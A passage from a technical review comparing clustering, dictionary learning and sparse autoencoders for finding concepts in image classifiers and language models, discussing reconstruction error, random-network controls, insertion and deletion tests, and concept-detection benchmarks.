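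Heap and colleagues' results support this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents fired on many words yet had accurate descriptions. In the random models, latents that fired on more words generally had worse descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones.

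So a high average description score is poor evidence of learned concepts, but reporting single-word latents separately would fix much of the problem. Similarly, a cluster that contains only occurrences of one word would probably appear in a random network too, so it makes sense to count only clusters with several different words, as Hawasly and colleagues did.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but made parts of the autoencoder random. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. The first had random, fixed atoms and learned only the encoder. The second let each atom move, but only within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The third had a random, fixed encoder and learned only the thresholds and the atoms.

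The versions were compared on two tasks, probing and editing. Probing chooses the latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on them. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Editing tries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

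| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Atoms close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The average description score was 0.88 for the version with atoms close to their random starting values and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful directions, though they say they are not rejecting sparse autoencoders.

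That conclusion is fair, but their claim that the random versions "match" the trained one is too strong. No random version matches it on everything. The version with random atoms comes close on probing with one latent but not on editing, where an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. Across three layers of two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs of each.

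Training can move atoms a long way towards real concepts even if they stay close to their random starting directions. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, the best match for a concept among 73,728 random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.09. Raising the minimum similarity to the start from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the possible 0.6 to about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. That score is harder to explain by atoms moving towards concepts during training.

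Barin-Pacela and colleagues found evidence that trained atoms contain useful information. On artificial data, they started classical dictionary learning from the atoms of a TopK autoencoder. The correlation between the recovered and true codes began at 0.87, compared with 0.30 when they started from random atoms. It reached 0.94 within 5 rounds with the trained atoms and after about 50 with the random ones.

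For clustering, the equivalent control is to use randomly chosen activation vectors as centroids. If they score as well as the centroids from bisecting k-means, the clustering algorithm has contributed little.

### Changing the activations

A direction can correlate with a concept even if the network doesn't use it. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher must change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Kim and colleagues tested their 2024 dictionaries with concept deletion and concept insertion.

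1. Write the layer's activation vectors as weighted sums of atoms.
2. Rank the atoms by how much they contribute to the network's score for a class.
3. For deletion, set the atoms' coefficients to zero one atom at a time, starting with the most important. After each step, run the reconstruction through the rest of the network and record the score.
4. For insertion, start with all the coefficients at zero and restore them in the same order.

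Each procedure gives a curve, which can be summarised by the area under the curve (AUC). Suppose a dictionary has four atoms, and the score for "junco" goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 during insertion, and from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 during deletion. The AUC is then 0.69 for insertion and 0.29 for deletion. A high insertion AUC and a low deletion AUC are good, so Kim and colleagues subtract the second from the first, which gives 0.40 here.

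The deletion area alone can mislead, because a bad reconstruction can also make it low. If another dictionary's full reconstruction gives "junco" a score of only 0.2, its deletion area can't be more than 0.2 unless the score rises as atoms are deleted. The difference between the insertion and deletion areas corrects for this, since the insertion area will be low as well. But even a large difference doesn't show that the atoms are separate concepts. An atom that combines a junco's head, its feathers and the snow around it could have nearly perfect curves, because it contains almost everything the classifier needs.

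Kim and colleagues also used these curves to test links between layers. They deleted or inserted atoms in one layer and measured how strongly a later layer's activations pointed along a chosen concept direction. The insertion curve sometimes rose above its normal level because the atoms that oppose the concept were inserted last. Deleting the atoms in random order, a useful control for the ranking, gave much flatter curves.

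Hoang and colleagues point out that the right baseline for measuring the effect of one sparse autoencoder latent is the autoencoder's full reconstruction. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.90 with the original activations, 0.70 with the full reconstruction and 0.65 with the reconstruction minus one latent. The latent's effect is 0.05, and the other 0.20 of the drop is due to reconstruction error.

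Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's scores for possible next tokens. Few latents had the same effect every time. Latents involved in recalling facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects that varied in a few regular ways. Latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the text had effects that varied widely, which makes sense because the word to copy was different each time. An inconsistent effect is therefore a reason not to use a latent to steer the model, but it doesn't prove that the latent is meaningless.

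Clusters can be tested by replacing each activation vector with its cluster's centroid and running the rest of the network. If the output hardly changes, the centroids keep most of what the later layers use. Suppose a language model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 with the centroids and 6.0 when the layer's overall mean replaces every vector. The centroids raise the loss by 0.4, compared with 3.0 for the mean, so they preserve 87% of the layer's contribution. Heap and colleagues' version for sparse autoencoders uses zeros instead of the mean, which usually makes the result look better. If zeros raise the loss to 11.0, the same centroids preserve 95% by this measure.

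This test favours large dictionaries, because with one cluster per vector the output wouldn't change. To test a pair of clusters, one can add the difference between their centroids to the vectors in one of them, which leaves the rest of each vector intact. If the clusters represent percentages and amounts of money, adding the difference to the vector for a percentage should make the model continue the text as if the number were an amount of money. Adding a random vector of the same length shows whether any change that large would have had a similar effect.

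### Warning signs

Many odd results have ordinary causes, which one should rule out before drawing conclusions about the network.

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Relative error above 1 | The encoder computes poor codes, or training and testing prepared the activations differently |
| Low relative error but explained variance near 0 | The activations have a large mean |
| The top ten exemplars agree but weaker ones don't | The direction mixes several properties |
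| The strongest patch looks irrelevant | The evidence is elsewhere in the image |
| A high detection score disappears on new examples | The candidate was the luckiest of thousands |
| Random directions detect the concept almost as well | The concept is easy to read from many directions |
| A random network gives equally good descriptions | Most latents respond to single words |
| A direction has no match in another run | The concept is rare, or many dictionaries fit equally well |
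| Clear exemplars, but removing the latent has no effect | Other latents carry the same information, or the network doesn't use it |
| Removing the latent has different effects in different contexts | The latent supports an operation, such as copying, rather than a fixed fact |

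## The three methods compared on an image classifier

Kim and colleagues ran all three methods on ResNet50 and measured how well each dictionary reconstructed the network's activation vectors. Bisecting k-means had the lowest error in six of the eight layers they report. This result is good evidence that centroids with Lasso codes make a workable dictionary, but much weaker evidence that the other two methods are worse, because the comparison seems to have been unfair to both.

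### The experiment

ResNet50 consists of sixteen blocks in four stages. Blocks are numbered from zero within each stage, so block 3.2 is the third block of the third stage. In 2024, Kim and colleagues ran the network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They kept one activation vector per image and layer, favouring locations that mattered to the classifier's output, and built a separate dictionary for each layer. Each dictionary has eight atoms per channel, so the sizes range from 2,048 atoms in the first stage to 16,384 in the last.

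The 2026 successor paper gives the errors for every second block. Kim and colleagues computed the codes for the centroids with the Lasso but took the sparse autoencoder's codes from its own encoder. Each cell in the table shows the relative reconstruction error, with the number of active atoms per vector in brackets.

| Block | Atoms | Bisecting k-means | Dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder |
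|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,048 | 0.37 (11) | 0.60 (10) | 1.90 (77) |
| 2.0 | 4,096 | 0.46 (15) | 0.61 (17) | 1.50 (87) |
| 2.2 | 4,096 | 0.62 (16) | 0.78 (18) | 1.25 (91) |
| 3.0 | 8,192 | 0.56 (24) | 0.65 (39) | 1.26 (129) |
| 3.2 | 8,192 | 0.69 (27) | 0.82 (20) | 1.53 (91) |
| 3.4 | 8,192 | 0.66 (31) | 0.79 (15) | 1.46 (61) |
| 4.0 | 16,384 | 0.61 (52) | not run | 0.51 (129) |
| 4.2 | 16,384 | 0.51 (105) | not run | 0.48 (143) |

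The counts of active atoms are calculated from the paper's zero-coefficient ratios, which make the codes look more alike than they are. In block 1.1, the ratio is 0.9947 for bisecting k-means and 0.9622 for the autoencoder. With 2,048 atoms, these ratios correspond to about 11 active centroids and 77 active latents.

Kim and colleagues chose bisecting k-means only for tracing how concepts in one layer affect those in the next. They used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in CLIP.

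### Why did dictionary learning do worse?

The comparison between bisecting k-means and classical dictionary learning is fairer than the one with sparse autoencoders, because both methods used Lasso codes. In blocks 2.0, 2.2 and 3.0, dictionary learning used more atoms than bisecting k-means and still had a larger error. In blocks 3.2 and 3.4 it used fewer atoms, which may explain some of its extra error there.

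This result is surprising because dictionary learning could start from the centroids, scaled to length 1, and then adjust them. If it solved each step properly, its objective on the training vectors could only fall or stay the same. A larger error with more active atoms therefore suggests that training reached a poor solution, or that the comparison did not use the same penalty for both methods.

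Even with the same λ, the penalty could affect centroids and unit-length atoms differently. Suppose an activation vector has length 10 and λ is 1. An atom of length 1 in the same direction gets a coefficient of 9, which leaves an error of 10%. A centroid of length 10 in that direction gets a coefficient of 0.99, which leaves an error of 1%. Both codes use a single atom pointing in the right direction, and refitting their coefficients without the penalty would remove the difference in error. Kim and colleagues don't report λ or say whether they rescaled the centroids.

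It is also plausible that dictionary learning found a poor solution, because it needs some care at this size. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 12,288 atoms on CLIP's image activations and solved for the code of each vector separately. In the plain version, 9,270 of the atoms were near-duplicates of others. Refitting the coefficients before each update of the atoms reduced this to 5,564, and also penalizing similar atoms that are active together reduced it to one. A dictionary in which three-quarters of the atoms are near-duplicates has far fewer useful directions than its size suggests, and this can happen even when the density of the data is not unusual.

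### The autoencoder's errors

The sparse autoencoder did worse than a vector of zeros in six of the eight blocks, which a competent baseline should not do. Kim and colleagues write that they followed the settings Templeton and colleagues had used on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model. Settings such as the penalty weight depend on the scale of the activations, so the same values may not suit twelve or more blocks of an image classifier.

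A few very short vectors may instead be inflating the average, because the relative error divides by the length of each vector. Suppose every reconstruction misses by a distance of 4, while 95% of the vectors have length 10 and 5% have length 0.2. The relative errors are then 0.4 and 20, and their weighted average is 1.38, even though the autoencoder rebuilds nearly all the vectors moderately well. Short vectors can't inflate the Lasso's average this way, because its relative error never exceeds 1. Reporting the median as well as the mean would show whether short vectors are the cause.

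The difference in solvers could also have a large effect. Choi and colleagues measured this effect on artificial data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms per vector. They trained autoencoders, froze the atoms and then solved for better codes. The table shows the explained variance for the ReLU design before and after this last step.

| Atoms | Similarity of learned to true atoms | Encoder's codes | Solver's codes |
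|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The solver removed about two-thirds of the squared error when the atoms were good, but didn't reduce it when they were bad. Running the Lasso on the ResNet50 autoencoder's atoms would bring all six errors down to 1 or less, but we can't tell from the published numbers whether they would end up near 0.4 or near 0.9. The experiment would take little work, since the atoms already exist.

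The autoencoder beat bisecting k-means in both blocks of the last stage, the only two layers where its errors look normal and the baseline seems to have worked. I wouldn't read too much into that either, because the autoencoder used more active atoms, with 129 against 52 in block 4.0 and 143 against 105 in block 4.2. A fair comparison would give both methods the same solver and the same number of active atoms.

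### Few vectors, and perhaps the same ones

With 50,000 vectors per layer, the average centroid is the mean of 24 vectors in the first stage, 12 in the second, 6 in the third and 3 in the fourth. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they measured the errors on these vectors or on new ones, which matters more as the clusters shrink.

If the n members of a cluster differ from a common centre by independent noise, their average squared distance to the centroid is (1 − 1/n) times the noise variance. For new vectors of the same kind, it is (1 + 1/n) times the noise variance. The members are closer because each one pulled the centroid towards itself. The squared error on new vectors is 9% larger than on members when n = 24, and twice as large when n = 3. When a cluster has only one member, its centroid reconstructs that member perfectly but may be useless for anything else. Lasso codes mix several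 centroids, so the exact figures would differ, but the direction of the bias is the same.

New activation vectors are easy to find, because each image has many other locations in every layer and ImageNet's training set has more than a million other images. The control with randomly chosen activation vectors as atoms must also be tested on new vectors. In the last stage, its dictionary would contain a third of the sample, so it would score very well on the training vectors even if it were poor.

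The amount of training data for the ResNet50 autoencoders is also unreported. Kim and colleagues trained their CLIP autoencoders on 500 million image patches. If the ResNet50 autoencoders were trained on only the 50,000 sampled vectors, they had one ten-thousandth as much data. Ghosh and colleagues found that even 5 million vectors were too few for a language model autoencoder to learn repeatable latents.

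A small sample may also help explain why the ranking changes in the last stage. In block 4.0, each vector activates 129 latents, so the average latent is active on about 390 of every 50,000 vectors, while the average centroid is computed from only three. The example of ten colours and ten shapes showed the same advantage of sums over clusters, and this advantage should grow as the clusters get smaller.

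### Insertion, deletion and a grasshopper

In the 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues also compared the dictionaries by inserting and deleting concepts in order of importance and tracking the classifier's score. Bisecting k-means had the largest gap between the areas under the insertion and deletion curves in most blocks. The autoencoder did worst in the early layers, but it had the best insertion results in the fourth stage and a larger gap than bisecting k-means in later layers.

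These results match the reconstruction errors closely, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the insertion and deletion curves also depend largely on how well a dictionary reconstructs the activations. An insertion curve ends at the score for the full reconstruction, so a dictionary that reconstructs the activations badly can't do well, even if its atoms are meaningful. In block 1.0, for example, bisecting k-means had the largest insertion area because its curve ended highest. Its deletion curve fell slowly because it started from the highest score.

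For a picture of a grasshopper, Kim and colleagues took the three most important concepts from each dictionary in block 4.0 and displayed the examples nearest to each concept. They found the autoencoder's concepts ambiguous and those from bisecting k-means more persuasive, with examples that showed antennae, eyes and bodies. The autoencoder nevertheless had the lower error in that block.

The comparison still covers only one class and three concepts per method, and the people who judged the concepts knew which method had produced them. Using nearest neighbours as examples also favours centroids. A centroid lies in the middle of real activation vectors, so its nearest neighbours are likely to resemble one another. An autoencoder's atom is one term in a sum and need not lie near any complete activation vector. The inputs that most activate its latent would be better examples. In 2026, Kim and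 colleagues called the grasshopper comparison a "qualitative sanity check" and chose their method based on the reconstruction errors and sparsity instead.

### A cat taken for a boxer

Kim and colleagues built these dictionaries to graph how concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in the next. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis had built similar graphs in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, one class at a time, also with k-means centroids as the nodes. In their graph for tow trucks, a wheel concept and an asphalt concept feed into "wheel on the road". Kim and colleagues use one dictionary per layer for all classes, so two classes can share a node.

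To draw the links between two layers, they take the following steps.

1. Write the earlier layer's activation vectors as weighted sums of centroids, using the Lasso.
2. Run this reconstruction through the network as far as the later layer.
3. Measure how closely the resulting vectors point along a chosen centroid there, giving more weight to locations where that centroid is strongly present.
4. Divide the credit for this alignment among the earlier centroids with integrated gradients.

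Integrated gradients increases all the earlier coefficients together from zero to their actual values and measures how sensitive the score is to each one along the way. Each coefficient's credit is its value times its average sensitivity. Suppose the score is the product of two coefficients, 2 and 3. The average sensitivity to the first is 1.5 and to the second is 1, so each gets a credit of 3, and the credits add up to the score of 6.

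Kim and colleagues applied this to a picture of a tiger cat that ResNet50 had classified as a boxer dog. The graph had two main routes. One began in the lower half of the picture, with concepts such as "striped feline face" and "striped feline legs", and led to "tiger cat" and "tiger". The other began in the upper half and led through boxer concepts to the wrong answer. A list of important regions would have highlighted the upper half too, but the graph also showed that the network had detected the cat's stripes and that the evidence for a boxer outweighed them.

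One could test this useful hypothesis about the mistake by removing the boxer concepts and checking whether the answer changes to "tiger cat". Kim and colleagues don't report that test for this picture, and they describe the graph as a source of plausible explanations rather than proof of cause. The graph also covers only what the centroids capture. A relative error of 0.69, as in block 3.2, leaves out almost half of a vector's squared length, so one should first check that the network still classifies the picture as a boxer when it runs on the reconstruction.

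The example also isn't evidence that bisecting k-means works better than the other methods. A graph can use any dictionary, and Kim and colleagues did not build a graph from the autoencoder's latents for the same picture.

### Other comparisons on images

Other studies of image models differ on which method is best, partly because they compute the codes differently. On the last layer of ResNet50, Fel and colleagues measured relative errors of 0.66 for k-means, 0.57 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.54 for principal component analysis (PCA). K-means had the highest error there, although the centroids in the table above did well. But Fel and colleagues represented each vector by a single centroid out of about twenty per class, while Kim and colleagues combined dozens of centroids from a much larger dictionary. The two results are compatible if most of the improvement comes from using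 the Lasso and a larger dictionary.

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Beattie, Stevens and colleagues ran a larger comparison on DINOv3, a recent image model. They trained each method on 100 million patches from ImageNet and measured the errors on separate images. K-means and the autoencoders each had 16,384 directions. To test the concepts, they used scenes in which people had outlined objects of 151 classes. For each class, they picked the direction that predicted it best.

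In the table, the error is the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the mean. Average precision measures how well the best direction detects each class. Purity is the share of a direction's 16 strongest patches that have the same label. The last column gives the share of classes that at least one direction detects with an average precision of at least 0.3.

| Method | Error | Active | Average precision | Purity | Classes found |
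|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.508 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 0.288 | 256 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.298 | 256 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.166 | 379 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka ReLU autoencoder | 0.591 | 6.5 | 0.319 | 0.808 | 0.405 |
| Matryoshka TopK autoencoder | 0.207 | 64 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

The autoencoders were much better than k-means at finding whole classes. The best autoencoder found 87 of the 151, while k-means found about 4. But k-means used 16,384 clusters, more than a hundred per class, so even a perfectly pure cluster would usually contain only about 1% of its class and get a very low average precision. The clusters' high purity fits this explanation. Beattie and colleagues also found a real failure, where the best cluster for "person" contained roads. Testing k-means with a few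 hundred clusters, or testing the larger groups in a bisecting tree, would help separate the effect of small clusters from real failures like this one.

The two Matryoshka rows are also relevant to the ResNet50 comparison. The Matryoshka ReLU autoencoder found more classes than the plain one, even though it had more than three times the error and far fewer active latents. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to which dictionary contains recognisable concepts, though a low error is a sensible requirement for tracing computations through a network.

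Beattie and colleagues also trained autoencoders on photographs of fish and tested them on ten labelled body parts. Parts that covered more patches generally had better latents. This agrees with the earlier calculation that training tends to use atoms for common concepts. They did not run k-means on the fish photographs to see whether it would do better with the rare parts.

Matrix factorisation has the least consistent record. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which non-negative factorisation gave more interpretable concepts than k-means or PCA. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that k-means was more faithful to the model than either alternative, for a classifier that represents objects as three-dimensional volumes. With 20 concepts per class, k-means scored 0.32 on a distance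 measure of faithfulness, where lower is better, against 0.39 for PCA and 0.83 for factorisation. All three methods kept the accuracy between 99.2% and 99.4%.

Stein and colleagues tested whether directions for colours and shapes combine by addition. PCA did best among the existing methods, with an average precision of 0.98, well ahead of dictionary learning and k-means. Semi-non-negative factorisation scored lower than both, at 0.78. Only the method Stein and colleagues designed for this purpose did better than PCA, with a perfect score. PCA's directions are at right angles to each other, which happens to suit colours and shapes in CLIP. On images of real birds, PCA led dictionary learning and k-means by only about 0.01.

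The best evidence comparing dictionary learning with autoencoders on images comes from Choi and colleagues. On CLIP, with 12,288 atoms, their improved version of dictionary learning found about 9,000 atoms that reappeared in other training runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU autoencoder. Its atoms were also more specific, with separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, while the autoencoder had one latent for beer bottles. Detecting labelled classes with the single best atom gave an average precision of 0.52 on CLIP, compared with 0.48 for the ReLU autoencoder, but on DINOv2 the autoencoder was slightly ahead, at 0.45 to 0.44. Dictionary learning seems at least competitive on image models once its training works, though it has to solve for every code separately.

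## Clusters and sparse autoencoders compared on language models

Clusters do better against sparse autoencoders on language models than they did on images. The members of a cluster usually have something recognisable in common, and cluster centroids often detect named concepts at least as well as the latents of public autoencoders. Clusters are worse than autoencoders for reconstructing and editing activations, and they miss concepts that are only ever a small part of a vector. Most of these comparisons use newly made clusters but ready-made autoencoders, so it is unclear how much of the clusters' success is due to the method.

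### A tree of clusters in Qwen

In a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, a researcher collected nearly 25 million activation vectors from layer 20 and clustered a random sample of 1 million. They left out the first token of each text, subtracted the mean and scaled every vector to length 1. Flat k-means divided the sample into 64 clusters. Five rounds of k-means with K = 2 then split every cluster in two each time, producing 2,048 clusters.

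The average final cluster contains about 490 training vectors, compared with three in the last layers of ResNet50. Because every cluster splits in each round, each of the first 64 gets 32 subclusters, whether it contains 0.5% of the vectors or 5%. The density of the data therefore affects the number of centroids in a region only through the first 64 clusters.

Some of these 64 clusters already had an obvious theme, such as adjectives, place names, biomedical terms or drug codes. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and abstract or social ones. The physical half then split into objects and spaces, and the abstract and social half into concepts and groups. But the first split of a verb cluster wasn't useful, because "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides, and some other splits just separated a single word from the rest.

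The word "in" also ended up in several clusters, but this split made sense. One cluster contained "in" after a verb, another contained it in medical texts, and a third contained it at the start of a sentence. The researcher also searched for texts whose consecutive tokens fell into a chosen series of clusters, such as "was" or "were", then a verb of construction, then "in". All six combinations in this example gave coherent results. The researcher found these cases by browsing, so we can't tell from them how often a split is meaningful.

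### Real clusters and decoys

The researcher also tested how recognisable the clusters were. In each of 500 trials, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read two sets of 20 short passages with one token marked in each. The real set contained the 20 passages closest to one cluster's centroid, and the decoy set contained one passage from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini identified the real set about 97% of the time, and was almost always right even for the first 64 clusters. It succeeded about 79% of the time for a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents, where the real set contained the passages that activated one latent most strongly.

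The researcher points out that the examples for clusters were much more selective. With 10.32 million vectors and 64 clusters, the average cluster has about 161,000 members, so the top 20 are the best 0.01%. Even with 2,048 clusters, they are the best 0.4%. The autoencoder's examples came from 2.55 million activations, or about 39 per latent, so the top 20 are about half of a latent's activations and include many weak ones, which are often hard to interpret.

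The average of 39 examples per latent is right if each of the 2.55 million activations is one latent firing once. If each is instead a token that activates 50 latents, the average latent has about 1,950 examples, and the top 20 are the best 1%. The clusters would still have had an easier test, but the difference in selectivity would explain less of the gap.

A fairer test would draw the 20 examples at random from all members of a cluster and from all passages that activate a latent. It would also take decoys from sibling clusters. A cluster that represents only a single word can pass the current test, because 20 passages that all have "in" marked are easy to tell from 20 with unrelated words marked. The researcher had not yet tried the test on a random network or compared trees from different seeds.

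### Replacing an activation with a centroid

To test whether the clusters affect the model's output, the researcher replaced the activation vector at the last token of a prompt. The new vector was the same distance from the dataset's mean as the original, but in the direction of a chosen centroid.

One cluster mostly contained the token "org" in lines of Java code that import packages. For a prompt ending in "import java", the unaltered model continued with a package from the "java" family. With the cluster's centroid in place, it continued with one from the "org" family, as if the last word had been "org". Another cluster contained full stops at the ends of sentences. When a prompt broke off mid-sentence at "was", this cluster's centroid made the model continue with a capital letter, as if a new sentence were starting.

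These two cases show that a centroid can replace a real activation vector, but they don't show how often this works. Replacing the whole vector also overwrites information unrelated to the concept, so it can't isolate the effect of one concept. A useful control would be to replace the vector with a randomly chosen member of the same cluster. If that works equally well, the centroid is probably just a typical occurrence of "org".

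### Letting distance set the number of clusters

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) instead sets a maximum distance, and the number of regions then depends on the data. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Take a sample of activation vectors, subtract a common centre and scale the results to length 1.
2. Measure the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of vectors, and use a low percentile as the threshold. At the 1st percentile, only one pair in a hundred is closer than the threshold.
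3. Go through a large body of text and prepare each vector in the same way. If the nearest exemplar is within the threshold, the vector joins its region. Otherwise, the vector becomes the exemplar of a new region.
4. Stop when a batch of 16,384 vectors opens no new region.

This is similar to the Leaders algorithm, which Hawasly and colleagues used to reduce the number of vectors before clustering. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the 10th percentile gave 203 regions and the 1st percentile gave 20,295. The method needs little data. Building one dictionary of 5,796 regions took 3.6 million vectors, about 1,100 times fewer than the 4 billion used to train the public autoencoder that Rumbelow compared it with.

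The threshold limits the width of every region, however many vectors it contains, so a broad, thinly filled part of the space gets more regions than a small, crowded one. This suits rare concepts that vary a lot, but it also means that any outlier can start a new region. The stopping rule can still miss rare concepts, because a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens is absent from about 85% of batches.

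The exemplar stays where it is when other vectors join its region. When Rumbelow used the running mean of each region's members instead, a few huge regions often contained most of the text. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the points 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8 arrive in that order on a line. With fixed exemplars, 1.2 is too far from 0, so it opens a second region, which 1.6 and 1.8 then join. With running means, the first two points have a mean of 0.4, so 1.2 joins them. The mean rises with each new point, so 1.6 and 1.8 join the same region.

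New vectors are also more likely to join large regions, because averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to each member. If the vectors in a layer have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with one another, the mean of a great many of them has a similarity of about 0.32 with a new vector. The mean of a large region is then closer to most new vectors than any single exemplar is, so the region keeps growing.

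### Which regions return

Exemplars depend on the order of the text, because the first vector to arrive in an empty area becomes the exemplar. Rumbelow built dictionaries from five different orderings, matched their regions one to one and compared the regions' means. The following score predicted how well a region would match:

D = log₁₀(n c²).

Here n is the number of members and c is their coherence, the length of the average of their unit vectors. Coherence is 1 when all the members point the same way. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 scores 2.4, while one with 100 members and a coherence of 0.9 scores 1.9.

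The rank correlation between this score and the similarity of matched regions was about 0.68. The highest-scoring fifth of regions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest-scoring fifth. The score is useful because a researcher can compute it from a single dictionary.

Most of the predictive power comes from the number of members, which alone had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.30 to 0.43 for coherence alone. Discarding low-scoring regions will therefore tend to discard rare concepts along with the accidental regions.

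### Detecting named concepts

The AxBench benchmark tests how well a method detects 500 concepts in short texts. The concepts come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to pick the region that best separated texts with and without the concept, then tested that region on 72 new texts. A text's score was the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's mean or exemplar.

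The table shows results for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B.

| Detector | Use of the labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means of texts with and without the concept | Compute a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar partitioning, region mean | Pick one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Classifier that only counts words | Train the classifier | 0.931 |
| Asking the model | None | 0.921 |
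| Best-matching autoencoder latent | Pick one of 16,384 latents | 0.911 |
| Exemplar partitioning, exemplar | Pick one of 5,796 regions | 0.832 |
| Autoencoder latent whose description supplied the concept | None | 0.755 |

The regions scored almost as well as directions computed from labels and slightly better than the best latents. But using labels to pick the latent raised the autoencoder's score by 0.156, six times the gap between the best latents and the regions. How a researcher chooses a candidate can therefore affect the score much more than the method that produced it. The word-counting classifier also did better than the autoencoder, so many of these concepts can be identified from vocabulary alone.

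Part of the small gap may come from how each method scores a text. Suppose a latent fires on 80% of the texts with a concept and on none of the others. The remaining 20% tie with the negative texts at zero, which limits the AUROC to 0.9. Cosine similarity to a region's mean gives the tied texts different scores, so it can still rank the missed 20% above most of the negative texts.

The means were also better detectors than the exemplars, although Rumbelow prefers exemplars for building the regions because they are real activation vectors. This makes sense because a single vector includes many details of its context that an average removes.

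Goldberg and colleagues compared k-means with sparse autoencoders on human-labelled images and texts. They grouped each layer's token vectors into 1,000 clusters and used labelled validation examples to pick the best cluster for each concept. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise each cluster's members and used its direction, which they call a cluster-based separator. The table shows F1 scores based on the highest token reading in each image or text. For comparison, it also includes separators trained on the concept labels.

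| Test | K-means | Cluster-based separators | Sparse autoencoder | Labelled separators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Materials in photographs (OpenSurfaces) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Objects and parts (Pascal) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Student essays | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Software reviews | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Emotions in online comments | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

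K-means matched or beat the autoencoders on every test in the table, but it had several advantages. Goldberg and colleagues made the clusters from the training part of each dataset and chose the best layer for each concept. For the autoencoders, they used public ones for fixed layers, because training new ones would have been too expensive. Both methods used CLIP for the images. For the texts, the clusters in the table come from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and the autoencoders from Gemma, so the difference between the models could explain part of the gap.

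Training a separator for each cluster made little difference on most tests. It helped with emotions in Llama, but it lowered the F1 score on student essays from 0.53 to 0.48 with Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

### Finding a hidden word

Rumbelow also tested exemplar partitioning on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give clues about a secret word without using it. The method built a dictionary of regions from each version's activations and searched for regions that the original model's activations never entered on the same texts. It then compared the mean of each such region with the model's vectors for individual words.

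In 17 of the 21 models, at least one region had the secret word among its four closest words. In two others, the closest words were clearly related, such as "novels" for "book". However, Rumbelow had to know the secret word to tell which region matched it. Checking only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the altered model revealed the word in 13 models.

This is good evidence that regions can reveal something nobody labelled in advance. The test was especially favourable to clustering, because the model had been altered in a way that strongly favoured representing one word. The test didn't include a sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't show which method is better at this.

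### What one region per vector leaves out

A dictionary can detect concepts well without reconstructing activations well. Rumbelow tested the dictionary of 203 regions with SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, by replacing each activation vector with its projection onto the nearest region's mean direction. The projections explained 53% of the variance. More regions would probably raise that figure, but each vector would still be reconstructed from only one direction.

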